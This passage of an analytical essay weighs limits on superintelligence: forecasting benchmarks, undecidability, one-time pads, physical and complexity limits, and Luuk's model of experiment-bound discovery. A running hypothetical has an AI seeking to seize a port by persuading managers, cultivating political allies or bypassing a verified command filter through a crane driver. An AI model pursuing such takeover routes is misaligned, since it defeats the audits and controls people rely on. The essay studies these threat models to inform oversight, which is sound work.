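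Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this comparison is unfair to people. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections have some merit. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which improves their accuracy. The institute also has to compare people and machines on different questions, and it warns that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

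The forecasting website Metaculus avoids much of this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The table gives results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and −20 means roughly that the professionals gave 22 per cent more probability to what happened.

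| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best individual forecasters in this contest are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places there in late August, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best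 human forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at this kind of forecasting, and so far it hasn't. But AI was far behind in mid-2025 and has since drawn level. We would expect a tie now whether AI had reached a ceiling near the human level or was on its way past it.

### Is there a ceiling?

The best scores are only weak evidence of a ceiling. The AI team's gain on Metaculus between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance. That could mean little room for improvement remains, or that two seasons are too few to show a trend.

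ForecastBench gives forecasters the price of each market question ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would score 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Some of the institute's own test models scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

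Good Judgment describes a Financial Times experiment on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI matched the market but didn't beat it. The AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a small private research group, finds that leading language models added almost no information beyond market prices between 2024 and 2026, and that larger models did no better.

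The market price probably isn't the best possible forecast, so these results may not show a ceiling on prediction. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, where lower is better. Superforecasters also added far more than the models did, according to the preprint. The evidence is thin with so few questions, but it suggests that the models were missing something that people could find.

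The published scores can't show how much room is left above the best forecasters. A score of 76.6 is 23.4 points short of perfect, and nobody knows how much of that gap is luck that no mind could foresee. Changes in the scores can also mislead. The superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026 because the benchmark rescaled everyone's results, while their forecasts were still the ones from 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, which should at least make the human comparison current.

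AI forecasters are also less proven on the questions that matter most for planning. Most benchmark questions are about what will happen, but an agent choosing between plans needs to know what would happen if it followed each one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions, and that experts think it is still behind the best superforecasters. Researchers are now testing AI on a computer strategy game, because they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

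Both kinds of forecaster have trouble predicting AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would by the end of the year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. AI solved one within months. A port authority that relied on the best available forecasts to decide when to improve its defences could easily start too late.

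### Steering without foresight

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that a powerful agent doesn't need to predict very far ahead. A person can learn to balance a broom upright on one hand without being able to predict which way it will be leaning a minute later.

Suppose the broom starts a hundredth of a degree from vertical, and its tilt doubles every fifth of a second. Left alone, it leans by ten degrees after two seconds and is clearly falling. If a machine measures and corrects the tilt five times a second, the error only doubles before the machine removes it, so the broom never leans by more than about two hundredths of a degree. A controller can continue like this indefinitely because it has to predict only as far as its next correction, while a forecaster has to cover the whole period with one measurement.

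Unlike a forecaster, a controller has to keep observing the system and be able to push it hard enough and soon enough. Nobody can push the atmosphere hard enough to hold a storm in place. A small push now would change next month's weather, since small differences grow, but choosing the push that brings rain to a particular port on a given day would require a forecast that can't be made.

An agent that can't correct its course can still choose a plan that needs little foresight. A plan that needs several predictions to be right is as fragile as one that needs every step to work, so a plan that succeeds in most futures is better, even if it looks less brilliant. An AI that wanted the port might win friends in both political parties so that the election result didn't matter. It could also save money to keep its options open until it knew more. Barak and Edelman's point that skill helps less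 over long horizons therefore applies best to plans that someone has to fix in advance.

Some goals can't be reached by a plan that allows mistakes to be corrected along the way. A secret seizure of the port, for example, may depend on a single attempt. People also resist an AI's efforts. If an AI persuades a manager to relax a rule, next week's audit may restore it, and a simple, frequent audit can undo the work of a very clever agent that acts only occasionally. If the port authority cuts off the AI's access, the AI can no longer see what is happening or correct it, and whatever it set in motion will drift away from its plan. The limits on prediction therefore protect people most when the AI has little access to the things it wants to control.

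The port authority can use the same methods. It has little hope of predicting the moves of an opponent much more intelligent than its staff, but it can keep spare cranes, paper records and a cash reserve, and check often enough to catch a small loss of control before it grows.

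## Problems that no amount of intelligence can solve

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single method can answer every question of a certain kind about computer programs. A superintelligence couldn't get round this proof by thinking harder. Few limits on intelligence are as firm. Others depend on physics, on unproved conjectures, or only on nobody having found the answer yet. AI settled several of the conjectures during 2026, and not always in favour of the limit.

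### The halting problem

A program that prints the day's sailings soon finishes, while one that keeps adding one to a number runs forever. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker, which reads the text of any program, together with its input, and always reports correctly whether that program would finish. Turing's argument shows that Checker can't exist:

1. Write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program as its input.
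2. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would finish if its input were its own text.
3. If Checker reports that it would finish, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker reports that it would run forever, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker reports that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever. If Checker reports that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Checker is wrong in both cases.

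The argument doesn't depend on who wrote Checker, so it applies to a superintelligence's programs too. But it rules out only a method that works for every program. People can often tell what a particular program will do, though it sometimes takes them a long time. For example, mathematicians can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether it would ever stop. A proof found with AI that month showed that the hypothesis is true, so the program will run forever.

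Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it would never stop. This is little help in practice, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states.

### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a system of axioms and rules is free of contradictions, can express and prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and has axioms that a program could list, then there is some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel also proved that such a system can't prove that it is free of contradictions.

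Turing's result shows why, at least for systems that prove only true statements. If such a system could settle every statement of the form "this program finishes", anyone could build Checker by having it list the system's proofs until one settled the question.

Gödel showed that a formal system can leave some statements unsettled, but a system with more axioms may prove them. His result therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. Raye argues from results of this kind, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, that a superintelligence could never verify its own soundness or be certain that an improved version of itself had kept what mattered. This may well be true, but the port authority runs a port without having proved that its own reasoning is consistent, and an AI could try to take the port without a proof that it would never make a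 mistake.

### A message that nobody can read

Suppose the harbourmaster has to send a deputy the code to the port's gate, 7315, while an AI reads every message. The harbourmaster and the deputy have already met and agreed on a secret random number, 2846. The harbourmaster adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping any tens, so that 7 and 2 make 9 and 3 and 8 make 1, and sends the result, 9151. The deputy subtracts 2846 in the same way and recovers the code.

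The AI knows only that the message is 9151. If the secret number was 2846, the code is 7315, but if it was 9151, the code is 0000. Each of the 10,000 possible codes fits exactly one secret number, and all the secret numbers were equally likely. The message therefore adds nothing to what the AI already knew about the code, however intelligent the AI is. In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that this method, the one-time pad, has perfect secrecy.

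The proof requires a key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If the harbourmaster used 2846 again to send next week's code, 7320, the encrypted message would be 9166. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other gives 0015, which is also the difference between the two codes, so the AI would learn that the first two digits hadn't changed. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had printed some key pages twice.

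Perfect secrecy also protects only the message. An AI that can't decrypt it could still get the code by bribing the deputy, pointing a camera at the keypad, or sending someone to try all 10,000 combinations.

### What physics allows

One-time pads are inconvenient because each message uses up a key as long as the message itself. Most computers instead encrypt many messages with one short key, often 256 bits long. An eavesdropper could in principle try every key until the message made sense, so the message's secrecy depends on how much work that would take.

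Physics sets a minimum cost for some of this work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses this to limit how fast any thinking machine with a given power supply could process information. It also gives the cost of counting through all the keys, if the computer erases just one bit for each:

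- At room temperature (300 kelvin), a bit costs 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.
- There are 2<sup>256</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>, keys, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules.
- The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules a second, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>44</sup> over a lifetime of ten billion years.
- Counting through the keys would therefore take the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns.

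Cooling the computer to three degrees above absolute zero would reduce the energy only a hundredfold. The length of the key matters far more. By the same calculation, counting through all 128-bit keys takes about 10<sup>18</sup> joules, roughly what the world's power stations generate in three days. Landauer's principle alone therefore doesn't rule out this attack on 128-bit keys, but they are still safe from it because real chips use vastly more energy than Landauer's minimum and testing a key takes many operations.

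The minimum energy requirement doesn't strictly protect the longer keys either, because it applies only to erasing information. A computer that could run every step backwards would erase nothing, but such reversible computers are still experimental and have to run slowly to waste little energy.

With a search method Lov Grover published in 1996, a quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of tries an ordinary search takes. Finding a 256-bit key would then take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Most of them have to happen one after another, so a machine doing a billion a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A million such machines would be only a thousand times faster. No one has a large enough machine, either. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson considers it settled that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones at some tasks,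 but writes that scalable, error-correcting machines are "still in the future".

An intelligent attacker would look for a flaw that made it unnecessary to try every key. If the port's software had generated its key using only its installation time, to the nearest second, an attacker who knew the year would have about 32 million keys to try, and a laptop could try them all.

The other physical limits are mostly just as remote from anything an AI would need to do:

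| Limit | What it restricts | How it compares with present technology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast signals travel | A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth's surface, during which a chip can take 200 million steps |
| Landauer's principle | Heat from erasing information | A gigawatt data centre could erase up to 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits a second. A data centre of that size now does very roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second |
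| Bremermann's limit | Computing speed for a given mass | A kilogram of matter could process about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth could count through 2<sup>256</sup> keys in about two and a half minutes |
| Bekenstein bound | Information in a given space with a given energy | A one-kilogram ball 20 centimetres across could hold up to 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The largest drives now hold about 10<sup>15</sup> |

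The speed of light is the only one of these limits likely to hinder an AI much in the near future. Copies on different continents couldn't share every thought as they had it, so a worldwide AI would have to work more like an organisation than like one mind. Raye stresses that no intelligence can get past any of these limits, but concedes that better use of existing computers could produce an enormous amount of new knowledge.

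### P versus NP

Many planning problems become too large long before a computer approaches the limits of physics. A ship that has to visit 10 ports, including its home port, and return home has 181,440 possible routes, ignoring direction. With 20 ports, it has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example, the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying them all.

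Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of these easy problems, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The friendship problem, the shipping problem (in the form "is there a route shorter than a given length?") and tens of thousands of others are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. If no such method exists, P and NP are different.

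Fortnow believes that P and NP are different and that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every possible neural network. One of Fortnow's readers objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and that people once had equally good reasons to think other famous problems were hopeless.

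Even a proof that P ≠ NP would restrict a superintelligence less than it might seem. It would establish worst-case hardness, meaning that every fast method fails on some instances of these problems, but the instances people need to solve could still be easy. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. They have also found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An AI that routed the port's ships this well would lose almost nothing by not finding the perfect route. Fortnow similarly expects that even if P ≠ NP, programs could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

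Good approximations aren't always available. Suppose the port wants a camera on at least one end of every road between two junctions. A simple method never uses more than twice as many cameras as necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Together with earlier work, the proof implies that no fast method can guarantee noticeably better than twice the minimum, unless P equals NP. A superintelligence would face the same barrier, but again only in the worst case, and it might well find the minimum for the port's actual roads.

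### Conjectured limits that moved

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger version of P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which *n* yes-or-no decisions must satisfy a list of rules, each involving three of the decisions. For example, a rule might require a port to admit the tanker, close the north quay or call in a second tug. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers have derived from it hundreds of results about how long other problems must take to solve.

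The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about 2<sup>*n* log log *n*/√log *n*</sup> steps, ignoring constants, with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. The new exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Anthropic then released its own proof and two researchers posted simpler ones.

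The refutation doesn't help anyone plan a port's day, however. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Claude, estimated how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> decisions for Anthropic's method to beat the others. That number has about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of methods built on the same plan can't beat the best existing ones on problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> decisions.

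Most of the results derived from the hypothesis also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) base them on an older conjecture from 1990, which implies that no method can solve 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> steps for any fixed *c* below 1. The 1990 conjecture is unproved, so it could also turn out to be false.

AI has also proved that a suspected limit is real. Suppose a port has as many berths as ships, and each ship fits only some of the berths. Finding one way to give every ship its own berth is easy, but counting all the ways is thought to be very hard. This count is called the permanent, and for two ships and two berths it has the form *ad* + *bc*. The determinant, which in the two-by-two case is *ad* − *bc*, looks almost the same but is easy to compute.

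In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a table of numbers in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the field's most important result of the year so far, but explains that it doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than additions and multiplications alone. The proved minimum is also low. For a table with *n* rows, it is 2 raised to a multiple of (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>. If that multiple were one, the minimum for a thousand rows would be only about three million steps, while the best known methods need something like 2<sup>1000</sup>.

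Many limits on what intelligence can solve are conjectures, and encryption shows why this matters. A large quantum computer could break some of the encryption now in use, so governments are replacing it with systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These systems are secure only if it is hard to find particular points in the grid, and nobody has proved that it is.

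The US government adopted two lattice standards in 2024, after years of public review in which cryptographers tried to break the candidates. One rival, SIKE, relied on a different problem that had looked hard for about a decade. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A port authority that switches to the lattice standards also relies on a problem nobody has proved hard. A one-time pad is the only protection mentioned here that comes with a proof against every possible eavesdropper.

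### Problems that were only unsolved

Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, yet nobody had shown that proving it was beyond human or machine ability. Long failure is weak evidence of a limit, partly because people stop trying. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

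Slow progress can mislead in the same way. Multiplying two tables of *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps by the method taught in schools. Faster methods lower the exponent, but it can't go below 2, because just writing down the answer takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Between 1990 and 2024 researchers lowered the best known exponent only from 2.376 to 2.371, which might have suggested that little improvement was left. In October 2026 OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, with a computer-checked proof, and so closed about a third of the remaining gap.

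These successes don't show that AI will solve most open problems. *Open No More* notes that OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it attempted. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, thinks AI will keep solving conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief". He suspects these are a small proportion of open problems, and says we don't know in advance which they are. A port authority that relied on a problem staying unsolved wouldn't know in advance whether it was one of them.

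### From general limits to particular feats

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* groups the fundamental limits on a superintelligence under six headings. The last column below adds what an AI that wanted the port might do about each.

| Kind of limit | Examples from Genewein and colleagues | A possible way round it at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and limits on computing speed, energy and storage | Choose a plan that needs less computation |
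| Real time | Experiments on things too complex to simulate take as long as they take | Choose a plan that needs few experiments |
| Physical manipulation | Building takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible | Buy or hire cranes that already exist |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | Install a sensor, or choose a plan that works either way |
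| Complexity theory | P versus NP and similar questions | Accept a plan slightly worse than the best |
| Logic | The halting problem and Gödel's theorem | Use only programs simple enough to analyse |

Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat. Hardly any real goal is defined precisely enough for anyone to prove that every way of reaching it breaks one of these limits. The gate code is an exception because the task specifies exactly what the AI can observe. An AI that sees only the harbourmaster's encrypted message provably learns nothing about the code.

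Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical upper limit on intelligence. The limit is AIXI, an imaginary agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe, gives simpler worlds more weight, and discards those that conflict with what it observes. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds. No other agent does better on average across all these worlds when they are weighted this way, although another agent may do better in a particular world. The same theory implies a limit on how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data.

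Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to identify which of the programs describing possible worlds run forever without producing anything. This is a form of the halting problem, which no program can solve. Programs can approximate AIXI and get better with more computing power, but the simplest approximations need enormous increases in computation for small gains. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a limit near human intelligence, and little idea of how close to AIXI a real machine could come.

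AIXI would also have some of the same limits as less intelligent agents. It would learn nothing about the gate code from the number 9151. In its original form, it can't represent itself as part of the world, so it couldn't consider that the port authority might unplug its computer. Researchers have since extended the theory to agents that can represent themselves this way.

### Can people check what an AI will do?

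Undecidability might limit the people overseeing an AI more than the AI itself. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, imagine a program that reads any AI's code and reports whether running it would harm people. They show that no such program can always be right. For any program, one can write an AI that first runs that program and then, if it finishes, harms someone. This AI does harm exactly when that program finishes, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

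Raye draws a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. Raye argues that one superintelligence could predict another only by simulating it, so the two could not, in general, be transparent to each other.

Neither argument shows that the limit on judging all possible programs also applies to the ones people would actually use. By the same reasoning, no detector can always tell whether a program will ever print an invoice, but accountants still rely on programs that print them. A port authority doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can install only those it has verified and refuse the rest, including some that would have been harmless. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They could do this partly because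 they had designed it to be easy to verify.

However, the core of seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, while a large AI model contains hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Nobody has a precise definition of harm to check the model against, either. These practical difficulties would remain even if Turing's proof were wrong.

The authority could avoid some of these problems by verifying a small program that checks the AI's commands before they reach the cranes. If this program refuses any command that would lift a load over people's heads, the authority doesn't have to predict what the AI will ask for. But the proof would cover only the commands that pass through the program, and a crane driver who took instructions from the AI by telephone would bypass it.

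## How much must be learned by experiment

An AI that designed a new machine for seizing the port would have to find out whether the machine worked. It could infer part of the answer from what people already know, but the rest would require tests, which take time. Yudkowsky and titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, disagree about how much an AI could work out by reasoning alone.

### The falling apple

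In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, stars all over the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every second. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, realises that the changes encode a picture of another universe in about four million bits. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the third people have worked out much of that universe's physics. The senders think far more slowly than people do. In the senders' time, only three days pass between their first conversation with humanity and humans having tiny machines working in their world.

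Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's older theory more likely.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. One bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Narrowing a thousand equally likely hypotheses to one therefore takes about 10 bits, and narrowing a million takes about 20. A webcam image contains millions of bits, so the limit is far above anything people have achieved.

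But a bit of data helps only if the theories disagree about its value. In 2023 titotal pointed out, in *could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, that you learn very little from a photograph taken with the lens cap on, however many pixels it has. Once twenty frames have shown an apple speeding up steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Many theories also predict the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory looks less likely than these at first, because it requires an enormous mass outside the picture.

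Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, since they don't visibly move towards each other. Suppose each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart:

- The force between them is 6.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons.
- Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared.
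- In ten seconds each apple moves ½ × 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> metres, or about a billionth of a metre.

titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is harder still to see. One of the main pieces of evidence for Einstein was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

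One defence of Yudkowsky is that a program simulating general relativity could be quite short, so a reasoner that tried simple programs first would soon find it. To predict the video, though, the program would also have to describe a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes much more code than the laws of physics do. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

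Physicists have faced the same difficulty with real data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special theory of relativity explained the same result without the ether.

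Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, while titotal mainly denies that it would have good reason to believe the theory. Both could be right. But if an AI has thought of a hundred designs for a machine and one of them would work, it still has to find out which one.

The story also relies on experiments more than its moral suggests. Its humans wait decades for new pictures, read the senders' physics papers, place orders with the senders' laboratories and trick someone into mixing the resulting vials. An AI on Earth could likewise use other people's experiments and laboratories. titotal concedes that, given the same experimental results, an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did.

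### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how much an AI can infer from existing knowledge. He would train it only on what was known up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a much easier task than the falling apple, because the training data would include Mercury's orbit and the Michelson–Morley result.

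Several people have tried something similar. According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which summarised a report in Nature in September 2026, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He then described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

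We can infer little from these failures about what a superintelligence could do, because the models are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913* on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Only 0.13 per cent of this text came from papers of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, although the digitised books also include some science. Much of the physics and geometry that Einstein used was in German. The model scored 43 per cent on a set of easy school science questions, while a smaller modern model scored 77 per cent.

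Keeping later knowledge out of a model is also difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model meant to know nothing after 1930, but Luo and colleagues report that it could name the American president in 1936. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which was the new interpretation. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it could see the names, and 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers had disguised them. Even with the names disguised, it recognised relativity every time from the equation.

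More data would not necessarily have helped. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein can't have arrived at general relativity by finding patterns in data, because he had so little. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of inventing the assumptions themselves.

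The phrase "structurally incapable" now looks too strong. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance. Zahavy's history also partly supports Yudkowsky, since it shows that a good enough thinker needed very little data to form general relativity. Checking the theory took longer, because astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to photograph starlight bending round the Sun.

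### Luuk's model of discovery

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) offers a simple model of how much time a better thinker would save if it still had to run the tests. Hendrik Luuk works in research at Pfizer and at the University of Tartu in Estonia.

Imagine a researcher with a list of hypotheses, a fraction *r* of which would lead to an advance. She tests one at a time. Her intelligence, *b*, is the probability that she picks the best hypothesis on the list, which always succeeds if any can. Otherwise she picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Each test therefore has a chance of success of

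*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

If every test takes equally long, an AI with intelligence *b*<sub>1</sub> reaches its next advance faster than a person with intelligence *b*<sub>2</sub> by a factor of

*M* = [*b*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *b*<sub>1</sub>)*r*] / [*b*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *b*<sub>2</sub>)*r*]

Suppose the AI has *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the person has *b*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is any good:

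- The AI's chance per test is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.
- The person's chance per test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.
- *M* = 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8.

If every hypothesis were good, *M* would be 1, because choosing well would make no difference. As good hypotheses become rarer, *M* rises towards *b*<sub>1</sub>/*b*<sub>2</sub>, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it.

Suppose each test takes 30 days. The AI then waits 33 days on average for an advance, and the person waits 158. If a new machine needs ten advances, each building on the last, the AI takes about 11 months and the person a little over four years. Even a perfect chooser would need 300 days. If each test took one minute instead, the AI would finish in 11 minutes and the person in 53. The AI's speed-up over the person is the same, but a port authority that would have had most of a year to notice the AI's project would now have only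 minutes.

The ceiling of 9 depends on a guess about the person's *b*, which nobody has measured for scientists. If *b* were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. The minimum of one test per necessary advance doesn't depend on *b*, but it does depend on the model's other assumptions.

### The simulations

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents search through 100 hypotheses, some of which they can test only after confirming others. In the four settings below, the agents start with a tenth of the knowledge, and there are nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In one digital and one physical setting, ten hypotheses that many others depend on also require authorisation, which makes those tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one.

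| Setting | Ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (*b* = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (*b* = 1) | Speed-up of superintelligent over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap follows from the assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long, so it illustrates the argument but isn't independent evidence for it.

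Requiring authorisation reduces the superintelligent agent's speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8 in the digital setting. The superintelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so it spends most of its time waiting for permission, while the ordinary agent was already slow. The superintelligent agent is delayed more only in proportion to its original time, since authorisation adds 41 units to its total and 56 to the ordinary agent's. The simulated agents also can't forge permits or bribe the people who issue them.

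Two more settings show that the superintelligent agent's advantage is much larger when the search includes useless hypotheses. With 70 per cent of the knowledge already in hand and no useless hypotheses added, the superintelligent agent finishes in 12.2 units and the ordinary one in 22.0. Adding three useless hypotheses for each real one raises these figures to 13.1 and 97.8. Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for people who expect a very fast takeover, because a large advantage requires a search with many dead ends, and in the physical world each step of such a search tends to need a slow test.

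### What the model leaves out

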